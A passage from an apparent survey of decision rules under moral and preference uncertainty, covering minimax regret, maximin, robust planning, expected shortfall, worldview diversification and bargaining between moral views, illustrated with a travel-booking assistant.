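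The agent may do either A or B, although neither theory gives that answer on its own. Barry and Tomlin expect a similar result in the $30,000 case, in which Sue must give something but may decide how much more.

This is an attractive way to find a compromise between a strict view and a lenient one, but averaging makes the result depend on how many versions of an action are available. Suppose action A comes in 99 trivially different versions. The average wrongness of the full set, including C, is then only about 0.2 on the strict theory instead of 7, and the full set scores best. The agent is now permitted to do something seriously wrong because there are many ways to do something harmless. Barry and Tomlin point out that their method also needs a common scale for the wrongness of actions and for the restrictiveness of sets. They add that two sets can tie for first place, so an agent who is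 free to pick either one can in effect do anything in a larger set that scored worse. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, address the demandingness problem differently, by letting an agent maximise expected utility relative to any preferences that it is permissible to have.

### Directly opposed hypotheses

Compromise is hardest to find when whatever is good under one hypothesis is equally bad under the other. Suppose the traveller wants either as much sun as possible or as little as possible, and a destination with payoff s under the first hypothesis has payoff −s under the second. With credence p in the first hypothesis, its expected value is:

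p × s + (1 − p) × (−s) = (2p − 1) × s

If p is above one half, the assistant should book the sunniest place available, and if p is below one half, the cloudiest. A place with average weather is as good a choice only when p is exactly one half, because then all places are equally good. Diminishing returns can justify splitting money between two separate causes, but they don't justify a compromise here. If each extra hour of sun adds less value under one hypothesis, it also subtracts less under the other, so the options' values under the two hypotheses still lie on a straight line.

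Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* generalises this. An agent has a proxy V for what people want and knows that V may be wrong by some amount W, so that the true objective is V + W. If each possible W is as likely as −W, the corrections cancel when the agent averages over them, and it pursues V just as it would if it were certain that V was right.

A correction to the proxy and its opposite are usually not equally likely, because people know something about the direction of the error. Suppose a factory is meant to make nails, but the proxy counts straight pieces of metal. Adding the correction, W, to the proxy gives the number of nails. Subtracting W instead gives twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody would want to maximise. Once the agent gives less weight to objectives like that, the average correction is no longer zero, and the agent has a reason not to simply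 maximise the proxy. One reader replied that if little else is known about W, the agent may just find another policy that scores highly on the proxy and is equally bad for the true objective.

Another way to hedge is to choose an option that both hypotheses value equally. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who is torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is seriously wrong. She can give her savings to a fertility project, which is worth 10 on total utilitarianism and −10 on anti-natalism, or to a contraception project, for which these values are reversed. If she divides the money equally, the effects cancel out. But she can also pay for malaria nets, which are worth 3 on both views. Because the views agree about the nets, the nets have the highest expected value for any credence in total utilitarianism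 between 0.35 and 0.65, provided the views share a scale.

Some choices have no compromise option. Kaczmarek and colleagues try to add one to the trolley case by letting the bystander dangle George's legs over the track, so that George survives and only one of the two strangers dies. They conclude that this doesn't partly satisfy the theory that forbids pushing him, because it still violates his rights and uses him as a mere means. Dangling his legs closely resembles the mild harm in Barry and Tomlin's emergency, which was a good compromise because it scored −2 under the theory that forbids harming people, while the killing scored −20. Under a theory with no such difference between injuring George and killing him, the bystander would have no compromise available.

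## Minimax regret and other worst-case rules

In the holiday example, worst-case rules select the town even when it is worth only 5.5, because they rank options by how badly they could turn out. These rules don't use credences, so they appeal most to agents that have no good basis for assigning them.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin picks the option whose lowest payoff is highest:

choose a to maximise: min u(a, h), with the minimum over all hypotheses h

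*The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* credits the rule to the mathematician Abraham Wald, who adapted it from John von Neumann's work on games by treating Nature as an opponent. Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). It applies the same caution to regrets:

choose a to minimise: max R(a, h), with the maximum over all hypotheses h

In the holiday example, the best available trip is worth 10 under both hypotheses. Every regret is therefore 10 minus a payoff, and the two rules always agree. They can disagree when one hypothesis makes every option worse. Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether its client is keen to travel or would rather stay at home:

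| Action | Payoff if keen | Payoff if homesick | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week in the cabin | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Day trip | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Maximin leads to the day trip, which is one point better than the cabin for a homesick client and seven points worse for a keen one. Minimax regret leads to the cabin. The keen client's payoffs don't affect the maximin choice, because both of the homesick client's payoffs are lower. If the homesick client enjoyed both trips 5 points more, maximin would switch to the cabin, even though the differences between the trips, and therefore the regrets, would stay the same.

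Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) prove in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that almost any sensible way of ranking options is equivalent to maximising expected value with credences that may differ from option to option. Maximin, for example, evaluates the cabin as if the traveller certainly wanted a city and the flat as if the traveller certainly wanted nature. These credences make no sense as beliefs, because the traveller's tastes don't depend on the booking, so anyone who uses maximin has to defend it as a precaution.

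### Splitting patients between two treatments

The minimax-regret choice can be to divide a resource even when returns are linear and giving everything to one side would maximise expected value. Manski's main example is a planner choosing between two treatments for a large group of similar patients. Treatment A cures a share α of those who receive it, and treatment B cures a share β. The planner knows only that α lies between αL and αU and β between βL and βU. The planner gives B to a share δ of the patients and A to the rest.

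If B is really the better treatment, everyone should have had it. The regret is (1 − δ)(β − α), which is largest when B is as good as it could be and A is as bad as it could be:

largest regret if B is better = (1 − δ)(βU − αL)

If A is really better, the same reasoning gives:

largest regret if A is better = δ(αU − βL)

Giving B to more patients lowers the first figure and raises the second. The larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal:

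δ = (βU − αL) / ((βU − αL) + (αU − βL))

This assumes that either treatment could be better. Suppose A is an established drug that cures 60% of patients, and B is a new one that might cure anywhere from 30% to 80%. Then δ = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4, so 40% of patients get B. Whichever drug is better, the planner loses at most 12 cures per 100 patients. The largest loss would be 20 if everyone got A and 30 if everyone got B.

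Under maximin, the planner gives everyone the established drug, A, because the new one, B, might cure only 30%. An expected-value planner who thinks B will cure 55% on average also gives everyone A. The split protects against a large mistake in either direction, but the planner must treat similar patients differently. With a single patient, δ becomes the probability of receiving B, and the patient still gets one drug or the other. If the holiday assistant can choose only between the cabin and the flat, it tosses a fair coin under the same formula.

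Economists have applied worst-case rules to real programmes where the data leave the benefits uncertain. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) study programmes whose participants may have differed from non-participants in unrecorded ways, such as motivation. An analyst sets a limit on how strongly these differences could have affected the odds of joining. The method then selects the assignment rule with the best worst-case result within that limit.

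For a US job-training programme, a standard method that assumed no hidden differences recommended training nearly everyone. The worst-case method was more selective and favoured people with more education but low previous earnings. For Head Start, a preschool programme, the standard method recommended enrolling no children, while the worst-case method gave priority to children from families with lower incomes and less-educated mothers. A worst-case rule can therefore recommend treating more people than the standard method, or fewer. Both results depend on the limit the analyst sets on hidden differences.

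### Computing minimax regret

Finding the largest regret is easy with three trips and two hypotheses, but much harder when an agent must choose a whole policy and knows only rough bounds on the rewards. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, treat the problem as a game. The agent chooses a policy. An adversary then chooses a reward function within the bounds, along with the rival policy that is best for it, to make the agent's loss as large as possible.

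As before, a policy's value is the sum of the rewards, weighted by how often the policy reaches them. If r lists the rewards, and f and g list these frequencies for the agent's policy and the rival, the two values are r · f and r · g, and minimax regret is:

MMR = min over f of [max over g and r of (r · g − r · f)]

If MMR equals δ, the minimax-regret policy's expected value is at most δ below that of the best policy, whichever reward function within the bounds is the true one.

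The adversary has infinitely many reward functions to choose from, so the program starts with a short list of threats and adds to it. With the town at m = 5.5, the calculation could go like this:

1. The list is empty, so the agent picks the cabin arbitrarily.
2. The adversary replies that the traveller wants a city and that the flat would have been 10 points better. The program adds this threat to the list.
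3. The agent switches to the flat, which has no regret against the only threat on the list.
4. The adversary replies with a nature lover and the cabin, again for a regret of 10. The program adds this threat too.
5. The agent now picks the town, with a regret of 4.5 against each threat.
6. The adversary can't find anything worse than 4.5, so the calculation ends.

The agent's figure never exceeds the lowest achievable maximum regret, because it covers only some of the threats. The adversary's figure is the true maximum regret of the agent's current policy. When the two figures are equal, no policy has a lower maximum regret.

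Regan and Boutilier also used the method to decide what to ask a person. The program asks whether a particular reward is at least some amount, concentrating on uncertain rewards that matter to its own policy or the adversary's. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the program reduced its largest possible regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. It had found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50. At the end, about 68% of the uncertainty about the rewards remained, but it no longer affected the choice of policy.

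The second test divided computing resources between two servers, with 900 unknown rewards. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, when the program had asked about only 12% of the rewards. A version that used maximin asked about 68% of them and ended with higher regret. In the random problems, the minimax-regret version even had better worst-case payoffs than the maximin versions, except near the start, because it asked more useful questions.

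These were small problems. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, note that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case. One of the slowest steps is listing every policy that is best for some possible reward function. They sped this step up by orders of magnitude, but there can be very many such policies. Regan and Boutilier's approximation was off by well under 10% on average.

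In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) present a method for learning how much weight people give to six goals of a transplant system, such as years of life gained and fairness to disadvantaged patients. In simulations, it reached a given accuracy with fewer questions than a method based on minimax regret. However, they wanted to estimate the weights accurately, whereas Regan and Boutilier's program can stop as soon as it has a good policy.

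### When minimax regret guarantees success

Dennis and colleagues identify a class of problems in which minimax regret does what people would want, while maximin and averaging may not. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, and payoffs within each group vary by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. If some policy succeeds on every task where success is possible, minimax regret will select such a policy.

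The policy that always succeeds when it can has a regret of less than C on every task. On a solvable task, it loses at most the difference between two successes, and on an unsolvable one, at most the difference between two failures. A policy that fails on a solvable task has a regret of at least C there, so minimax regret rules it out.

Maximin can fail this test when some tasks are hopeless. In their example, one policy scores 0 on both of two tasks, and another scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximin selects the first policy because its worst score is 0 rather than −1, even though no policy can succeed at the second task.

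Their example against averaging has five tasks. A steady policy scores 75 on all of them, which counts as success. Each of five specialist policies scores 0 on a different task and 100 on the other four. With equal credences, the steady policy averages 75 and every specialist averages 80. Whatever the credences, at least one specialist averages 80 or more, so maximising expected value never selects the steady policy. Minimax regret selects it because its largest regret is 25, while each specialist's is 100.

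This example is a weaker objection to expected value than it looks. If success is all that matters, the payoffs should be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and averaging then favours the steady policy too. Minimax regret also stops favouring the steady policy if the agent may pick a specialist at random. The random choice averages 80 on every task, so its largest regret is 20, and an agent minimizing that regret would prefer it to the steady policy even though it would fail outright one time in five.

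Dennis and colleagues used minimax regret to train agents to solve mazes. If a program designs mazes to make the trainee score as badly as possible, it can simply block every route to the goal, and the trainee learns nothing. Their method instead trains the designer to maximise the difference between the trainee's score and that of a second agent in the same maze. Impossible mazes don't increase this difference, because both agents fail. The resulting trainees could solve complex test mazes that agents trained on random or worst-case mazes could not. This is good evidence that regret is a better training signal than the lowest payoff when some situations are hopeless.

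### Planning across many scenarios

Public planners often lack agreed probabilities for rainfall, prices or population when they make decisions that will last for decades. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, developed robust decision making for such cases. Analysts simulate each plan in hundreds or thousands of scenarios and calculate its regret in each one. They then search for the conditions under which a plan does badly, revise the plan and test it again. They usually look for a plan whose regret is small across a wide range of scenarios, which need not be the plan with the lowest maximum regret.

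Suppose a water company tests a proposed reservoir in 1,000 scenarios, and its regret is high in 120 of them. A search shows that in 100 of those 120, rainfall drops by more than a tenth while the population grows quickly. The company can then design a plan that does better in those conditions, perhaps with a smaller reservoir and a recycling plant. The method can therefore add a compromise to the set of actions as well as choose among existing ones.

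The count of 120 scenarios depends on how the analysts generated them, so it doesn't imply a 12% chance of failure. If they had included more dry futures, the count would have been higher. To decide how seriously to take the combination of low rainfall and rapid growth, the company still needs at least a rough judgement of its probability.

TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) states that RAND analysts often use Savage's rule, and recommends it for elected officials who may have to justify a decision afterwards. An official can expect critics to compare the result with the best alternative, but a rule that protects the official from criticism isn't necessarily the best one for the public.

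### Sensitivity to what is on the list

Minimax regret can change its recommendation when a new option appears that the agent doesn't take. Suppose there are two hypotheses and the agent can't use a lottery:

| Option | Payoffs | Largest regret with two options | Largest regret with three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (8, 3) | 3 | 7 |
| Second | (4, 6) | 4 | 4 |
| Third | (0, 10) | – | 8 |

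The agent takes the first option when only the first two are available, but switches to the second when the third is added. The third option raises the best possible payoff under the second hypothesis from 6 to 10, so the regret for a payoff of 3 rises from 3 to 7.

The agent now has more to lose by being wrong, but the first two options are exactly as good for the person as they were before. An assistant would struggle to explain to a traveller that it had changed their booking because of a hotel it never intended to use. Maximin avoids this problem by selecting the second option in both cases. Minimax regret is at least unaffected by dominated options, since they can't raise the best payoff under any hypothesis. Abdullah would therefore fund disease eradication with or without the migraine project, which reversed his decision under range normalisation.

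Choosing between pairs of options can also lead an agent in a circle. The assistant's three trips might have these payoffs under three hypotheses:

| Trip | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Third hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Hills | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| City | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the choice is only between the coast and the city, the city's largest regret is 2 and the coast's is 3, so minimax regret favours the city. It favours the hills over the city by the same margin, and the coast over the hills. Because of this cycle, an assistant that received one offer at a time would be open to a value pump, just like one that follows My Favourite Option. If it compared all three trips at the start, it would find that they tie, each with a largest regret of 3.

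The result also depends on the scale. If a city lover's payoffs were ten times as large, the cabin's largest regret would be 100, the duller town's would be 45 and the flat's would be 10, so the assistant would book the flat, however unlikely it was that the traveller loved cities. Worst-case rules don't need credences, but they do need a common scale, so they don't solve the problem of comparing moral theories.

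Implausible hypotheses cause a similar problem. Suppose the assistant admits a 0.1% chance that the traveller can't stand small towns, in which case the town is worth 0, the cabin 10 and the flat 5. The town's largest regret rises to 10, matching the other two trips, so the rule ranks all three equally. The assistant could ignore this hypothesis because it is so unlikely, but it would then be using a credence to decide which hypotheses count.

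### The half-range limit

The longest possible list of hypotheses makes it impossible to guarantee a good result. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that whenever a reward function R is on the list, so is its opposite, 1 − R. Over t steps, a policy that earns G under R earns t − G under its opposite. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn under R. The policy's two regrets are then:

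regret under R = M − G

regret under the opposite = (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

They add up to M − m, so under any policy at least one of them must be at least (M − m)/2.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies worst-case regret to a robot whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, the robot observes a high reward whenever it stands in the shower. That signal might be faulty, and standing there might actually be bad. But if the robot bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes might be the faulty one. If any pattern of faults is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

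*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) applies the limit to learning what people want from what they do. Someone who always books cabins may love nature and choose well, or hate nature and consistently choose the opposite of what they want. Both explanations fit all the evidence. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help much, because the first explanation can be turned into the second by adding little more than two minus signs to its program. A learner therefore can't rule out the opposite reward function from behaviour alone and has to assume something about how people choose.

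Turner, in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves a version that doesn't depend on the scale. Ordinary regret becomes ten times as large if someone multiplies all the rewards by ten, although this doesn't change which policy is best. Turner instead measures regret as a share of what is at stake:

proportional regret = (best possible value − value of the policy) / (best possible value − worst possible value)

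Reversing the reward function turns a proportional regret of x into 1 − x. One of the two must be at least a half, so no policy can guarantee a proportional regret below 50% if both reward functions are possible. A program that alternates between two squares, only one of which is valuable, achieves exactly 50%. Turner also shows that people may be able to get below this limit by correcting the program later, provided its early actions are reversible.

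The limit makes minimax regret look unhelpful in these cases, more because of the list of hypotheses than because of the rule. Nobody seriously believes that a traveller is as likely to want the opposite of every trip they have chosen as to want the trips themselves. An agent with credences can treat perverse reward functions as very improbable and do well on average, but it has no guarantee, because one of those functions could be the true one.

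Averaging can also do very badly in the worst case when the list is much shorter. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes environments in which at most two states report a false reward. After exploring, an agent that maximises the expected true reward settles on the state that looks best. If there are ten unsafe states, that state's true reward may be only 0.1 per step while another's is 1, for a regret of 0.9. Under the same assumptions, the ten states' true rewards average at least 0.55, so an agent that picked one of them at random would have an expected regret of at most 0.45. Settling on the state that looks best might still be the better gamble, but only if the agent's credences are reasonably accurate.

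### Arguments from axioms

One way to defend a rule is to show that it follows from requirements that seem reasonable on their own. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared worst-case rules and others in this way. Three requirements bring out the main differences. The averaging rule in this comparison gives every hypothesis the same weight, because the agent is supposed to have no credences:

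| Requirement | Equal-weight average | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new option never changes the ranking of the old ones | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding the same amount to every payoff under one hypothesis changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Listing the same hypothesis twice changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the equal-weight average satisfies the first two conditions along with a few milder ones, such as preferring an option that is better under every hypothesis. It fails the third, so no rule can satisfy all three and the milder ones. Minimax regret lets an unchosen option change the decision, but it ignores differences in how good life is overall under each hypothesis and doesn't depend on how finely the agent divides its hypotheses.

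But one of the milder requirements is that a rule must treat all hypotheses alike. Maximising expected value with unequal credences breaks that requirement but satisfies all three in the table. Splitting a hypothesis also splits its credence, so the expected value stays the same. The axioms therefore support minimax regret only for an agent that has no reason to think one hypothesis more probable than another. The travel assistant has such a reason, although a planner preparing for the climate of 2080 may not.

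According to Regan and Boutilier, Savage suggested minimax regret without endorsing it. The 1972 edition of his book *The Foundations of Statistics* lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices". He had come to think that carefully studying which decision rules are worth considering leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities.

### Between the average and the worst case

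An agent can be cautious without considering only the worst case. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) discusses a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. It scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs:

score(a) = k × best payoff + (1 − k) × worst payoff

The weight k, between 0 and 1, measures optimism, and at k = 0 the rule is maximin. The rule considers only an option's best and worst outcomes, so an option worth 10 under 99 hypotheses and 0 under one gets the same score as an option worth 0 under 99 and 10 under one.

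An agent that has credences can average the worst few percent of outcomes instead. Financial analysts use this measure, under the names expected shortfall and conditional value at risk, to estimate how bad a bad year could be. For a share q of the probability, the average payoff in the worst part is:

T(a) = max over t of [t − (1/q) × Σ p(h) × max(t − u(a, h), 0)]

At q = 1, this measure is the ordinary expected value, and as q approaches 0, it approaches the lowest payoff. The cabin has a 40% chance of being worth nothing, so its average over the worst 40% is 0. Over the worst 90%, its average is 5.56, just above the duller town's 5.5. An assistant that uses this measure books the town if q is below about 0.89 and the cabin if q is higher.

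This approach avoids several of the problems with minimax regret. An option's score doesn't depend on the other options, and splitting a hypothesis makes no difference. A hypothesis with a credence of 0.1% makes up at most a fiftieth of the worst 5%, so it can affect the decision if the stakes are high, but it can't determine the decision just by being included. But the agent needs credences, a common scale and a reason for choosing a particular q.

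In 2020, Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik applied the idea to programs that learn from demonstrations, in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Their method keeps a probability for each possible reward function and scores a policy by combining its overall average with its average in the worst few percent:

score = λ × overall average + (1 − λ) × average of the worst part

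If the worst part is 10%, the cabin scores 6λ and the duller town scores 5.5, so the assistant books the cabin only if λ is above about 0.92. A developer can therefore choose how much expected payoff to give up for protection against a bad result, instead of having to give up as much as maximin requires.

In *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models*, Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2026) train a classifier to make decisions such as whether to approve a loan. They give each case a moral score that combines consequences, duties and virtues, using weights that the developer chooses. Training penalises the model for the morally worst few percent of cases as well as for ordinary errors.

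The method averages the three moral theories before it looks for the worst cases, so its caution applies to cases and not to theories. If a decision is terrible by the standards of duty but acceptable under the other two theories, its combined score may be fairly good, and the penalty may miss it. A method meant to protect against choosing the wrong moral theory would have to look for bad results under each theory separately.

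Aijaz and colleagues tested the method on 770 university applications and 32,582 loan applications. Here θ is meant to set the share of the worst cases that the penalty covers:

| Method | Accuracy, university admissions | Accuracy, loans |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with no moral penalty | 98.30% | 91.94% |
| Penalty with θ = 0.05 | 97.38% | 91.03% |
| Penalty with θ = 0.08 | 94.11% | 89.01% |
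| Penalty with θ = 1 | 58.16% | 79.46% |
| Moral rule overrides the network | 57.86% | 69.46% |

A small penalty lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. The tests don't measure whether the worst decisions became morally better. The printed formula adds the threshold, whereas the standard formula for a shortfall subtracts it, so the penalty has no minimum unless something else limits the threshold. The formula also divides by zero at θ = 1.

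## Splitting and bargaining between moral views

Worst-case rules need a common scale for payoffs, though they don't need credences. An agent that is unsure between moral views and can't compare their scales might instead divide its money or influence among the views in proportion to its credence in each.

### Splitting a budget by credence

Kaczmarek and colleagues start with Jane, who is giving away her fortune. One moral theory she takes seriously recommends deworming pills for children abroad, and another recommends soup kitchens near her home. They find it intuitive that she should divide the money according to her credences. Under the principle they call Proportionality, someone with x% credence in a theory should use x% of their resources in the way it recommends.

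Expected value gives a different answer. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in the deworming view, on which a dollar does five times as much good there as in a soup kitchen. She has 40% credence in the soup-kitchen view, on which the reverse is true. If d per cent of the money goes to deworming, the payoffs are:

deworming view: 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d

soup-kitchen view: d + 5 × (100 − d) = 500 − 4d

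expected value: 0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

Each extra per cent Jane gives to deworming adds 0.8 to the expected value, so she should give it everything, which yields 340. The 60–40 split yields 308, about 9% less, but it raises the payoff under the soup-kitchen view from 100 to 260.

Kaczmarek and colleagues admit that two features of the case make splitting attractive. Neither charity helps or hinders the other, and according to both theories this donation is one of the most important moral choices Jane will make. A sceptic could add that people who want to split may be assuming diminishing returns, in which case maximising expected value may also involve splitting the donation to some degree.

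### Worldview diversification

Some very large donors already divide their money in roughly this way. *Worldview Diversification* describes how Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, splits its funding among four worldviews, which are broad sets of moral and factual assumptions. One prioritizes measurable gains in human wellbeing, and the others prioritize preventing global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and animals. The funder sets each worldview's share largely by how credible it finds that worldview overall, without a precise formula.

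*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky 2016) shows why a single calculation is so unstable. By the estimates of the time, a malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100, while corporate campaigns could spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, that is equivalent to 100 years of hen life per dollar. The campaigns then do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the charity if a hen's year counts as much as a person's, 100 times as much if it counts for a hundredth, and no good if hens don't matter. Very few moral weights would make the two causes roughly equal.

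Coefficient Giving diversifies mainly because these worldviews may not be measurable on a common scale, and it accepts that it will therefore not maximise impact by any single standard. It also gives practical reasons, such as having experienced staff in place if its views change, and says that smaller donors may sensibly concentrate on one area.

Karnofsky also offered an argument from expected value. Suppose there are ten worldviews, giving to one of them does five times as much good as giving the same amount to any other, and giving ten times as much to a worldview does only twice the good. Putting everything into the best one yields 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while an even spread yields 5 + 9 = 14. With these returns, the even spread does more good only if giving to the best worldview is less than nine times as good as giving to the others. Karnofsky accepted that the argument fails when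 giving to one worldview does orders of magnitude more good, as the hen campaigns do under many moral weights.

Karnofsky also imagined people with different values making an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with a vast fortune will support everyone's favourite causes up to the point of diminishing returns. On the same figures, the rich person would do half as much good by their own standards, and the others would do far better than without it. This is a good reason for generosity between people, but it is less clear that a donor owes the same generosity to a theory they think might be true.

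Sempere (2023) objects in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed annual budgets can waste money by every worldview's standards. Suppose a foundation gives the same sum to health and to animals each year. This year, an extra $1 million for health would achieve 10 units, while the last $1 million for animals achieves only 2. Next year, an extra $1 million for animals would achieve 6 units, while the last $1 million for health achieves 5. If the foundation moves $1 million from animals to health this year and does the reverse next year, health gains 5 units overall and animals gain 4.

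Annual budgets cause part of the problem. Even a foundation with a single cause would waste money if it spent the same amount in good years and bad ones. Letting funders save or borrow within each worldview's budget would help. They could also arrange trades between worldviews. Sempere considers trading a patch, because the exchange rates would depend on accidents such as which side negotiates harder. He would rather have funders estimate how much they value progress in one cause relative to another, although he admits these estimates are still rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future.

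### The Nash bargaining solution

Worldviews that trade need a way to divide the gains. The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known rule for bargainers in 1950, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt adapt it to moral uncertainty. The disagreement point is the outcome that follows if there is no deal. Writing d(h) for its payoff under hypothesis h, the rule is:

choose a to maximise: Π (u(a, h) − d(h))^p(h), multiplied over all hypotheses h

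The agent considers only options that are at least as good as the disagreement point under every hypothesis. Each bracket is the gain over that point, and the credence is the exponent, so a gain matters more under a more credible hypothesis. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

Σ p(h) × log(u(a, h) − d(h))

A logarithm rises with the number inside it, so the same action maximises both expressions. The rule therefore maximises the expected logarithm of the gain. Increasing a gain from 1 to 2 counts as much as increasing it from 5 to 10, so the rule tends not to select actions that give very little gain under any credible hypothesis. With equal credences, it ranks gains of 4 and 4 above gains of 2 and 6, because 4 × 4 = 16 is more than 2 × 6 = 12.

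The hypotheses don't need a common payoff scale. Multiplying every payoff under one hypothesis by ten raises the sum by the same amount for every option, so the choice stays the same. Splitting a hypothesis into identical copies doesn't change the choice either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original credence.

In the holiday example with m = 5.5, take the disagreement point to be (0, 0), the lowest payoff available under each hypothesis. Let the assistant book the town with probability t and the cabin otherwise. The payoff is then 10 − 4.5t if the traveller wants nature and 5.5t if they want a city, so the assistant maximises:

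0.6 × log(10 − 4.5t) + 0.4 × log(5.5t)

The slope is zero when 0.4/t = 2.7/(10 − 4.5t), which gives t = 8/9. The assistant books the town with probability 8/9 and the cabin with probability 1/9, for payoffs of about (6, 4.9). The expected value is 5.56, slightly more than the town's 5.5 but less than the cabin's 6.

At a credence of 0.95 in nature, the probability of the town falls to 1/9. At that credence, minimax regret would still select the town and expected value would select the cabin, both with certainty. Bargaining shifts gradually between the town and the cabin as the credence changes. If the cabin and the flat are the only trips, bargaining gives the cabin a probability of 0.6 and the flat 0.4, matching the credences.

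### The moral marketplace

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's rule treats credence as bargaining power, whereas Kaczmarek and colleagues treat it as property. In their moral marketplace theory, each moral theory has an imaginary representative who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. Plant, one of the group, had sketched this idea earlier in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) and called it internal bargaining. Representatives can spend their shares as they like or make deals. If they can't agree, each spends its own share, and that outcome is the disagreement point.

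In Jane's choice between deworming and soup kitchens, neither representative has anything to offer the other, so each funds its own cause and Jane divides the money 60–40. She would depart from this proportional split only if a different use of the money were better under both theories.

A deal is possible in the earlier case in which Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. Fertility spending was worth 10 and −10 on the two views, contraception the reverse, and malaria nets 3 on both. Each representative owns half the money. These are the payoffs by utilitarian standards:

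| | Anti-natalist half goes to contraception | Anti-natalist half goes to nets |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian half goes to fertility | 0 | 6.5 |
| Utilitarian half goes to nets | −3.5 | 3 |

The utilitarian representative does better by funding fertility, and the anti-natalist one by funding contraception, whatever the other does. If they act separately, their spending cancels out and they get 0, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by buying nets together. Derek Parfit called this kind of situation an Each-We Dilemma.

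A contract solves it. Writing f, c and m for the shares of the money that go to fertility, contraception and nets, the product of the two gains is:

(10f − 10c + 3m) × (−10f + 10c + 3m) = 9m² − 100(f − c)²

This is largest when all the money goes to nets. The marketplace theory uses the version of Nash's rule without credences as exponents, because the credences have already determined what each representative owns. If Jane's credence in total utilitarianism were 0.6, its representative would have a better fallback if there were no deal, so it could demand more. The contract would then give about 12% of the money to fertility and 88% to nets. An agent that maximises expected value would still give everything to nets at that credence, if the two theories share a scale.

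The theory limits the influence of improbable views. The representative of a religion with 1% credence controls 1% of the money, however many souls the religion promises to save, unless that representative can offer the others something they want. The theory also leaves people some freedom. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who has saved for a car and is mostly confident that he may buy it, but has some credence in a view that requires him to give the money to a malaria charity. If that credence is 10%, he must give 10% of his savings and may do as he likes with the rest.

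In many choices, the agent has nothing to divide. Each theory's representative then gets a lottery ticket whose chance of deciding the choice equals the agent's credence in that theory, and the representatives can make contracts before the draw. In the flooded mine with giraffes and canaries, a fair draw between the two theories' favourite shafts is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Leaving both shafts open is worth at least 16 and 8 respectively, so both representatives agree to it.

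When no deal is possible, as in the trolley case, the agent either holds the draw or takes its most probable result without holding it. When two theories disagree about which of two options is better, the second method ignores the stakes. Devon, who was 75% sure that fish have no moral weight, would order the fish curry, just as he would if he bet on the most probable hypothesis.

The version without a draw also has an odd result in the holiday example. At m = 5.5, the draw is worth 6 if the traveller wants nature and 4 if they want a city. The nature representative would refuse a contract to book the town, because 5.5 is less than 6. If contracts can include a further lottery, the two representatives settle on an 81% chance of the town and a 19% chance of the cabin, which is worth about 6.4 if the traveller wants nature and 4.4 if they want a city. The town is now the most probable outcome,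 so the assistant books it for certain, even though the nature representative would have refused a contract to do that.

A more basic doubt is whether hypotheses about a traveller should each get a share of the decision at all. The two halves of a divided coach party are people with a claim to fair treatment, but a false guess about one traveller's tastes has no such claim, so giving it a share is worthwhile only if that helps the traveller.

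### Objections to bargaining

Real negotiators can find out what will happen if talks fail. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so an agent has to choose the disagreement point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no clearly correct choice. It could be the lowest payoff under each theory, a draw weighted by credence, or some outside default such as doing nothing. Under their rule, with the duller town and a 0.6 credence in nature, the choice matters a good deal:

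| Disagreement point | Payoffs without a deal | Chance of the town | Payoffs with the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest payoff under each hypothesis | (0, 0) | 89% | (6.0, 4.9) |
| Draw weighted by credence | (6, 4) | 79% | (6.4, 4.4) |
| No trip, if a nature lover would quite enjoy staying at home | (3, 0) | 62% | (7.2, 3.4) |

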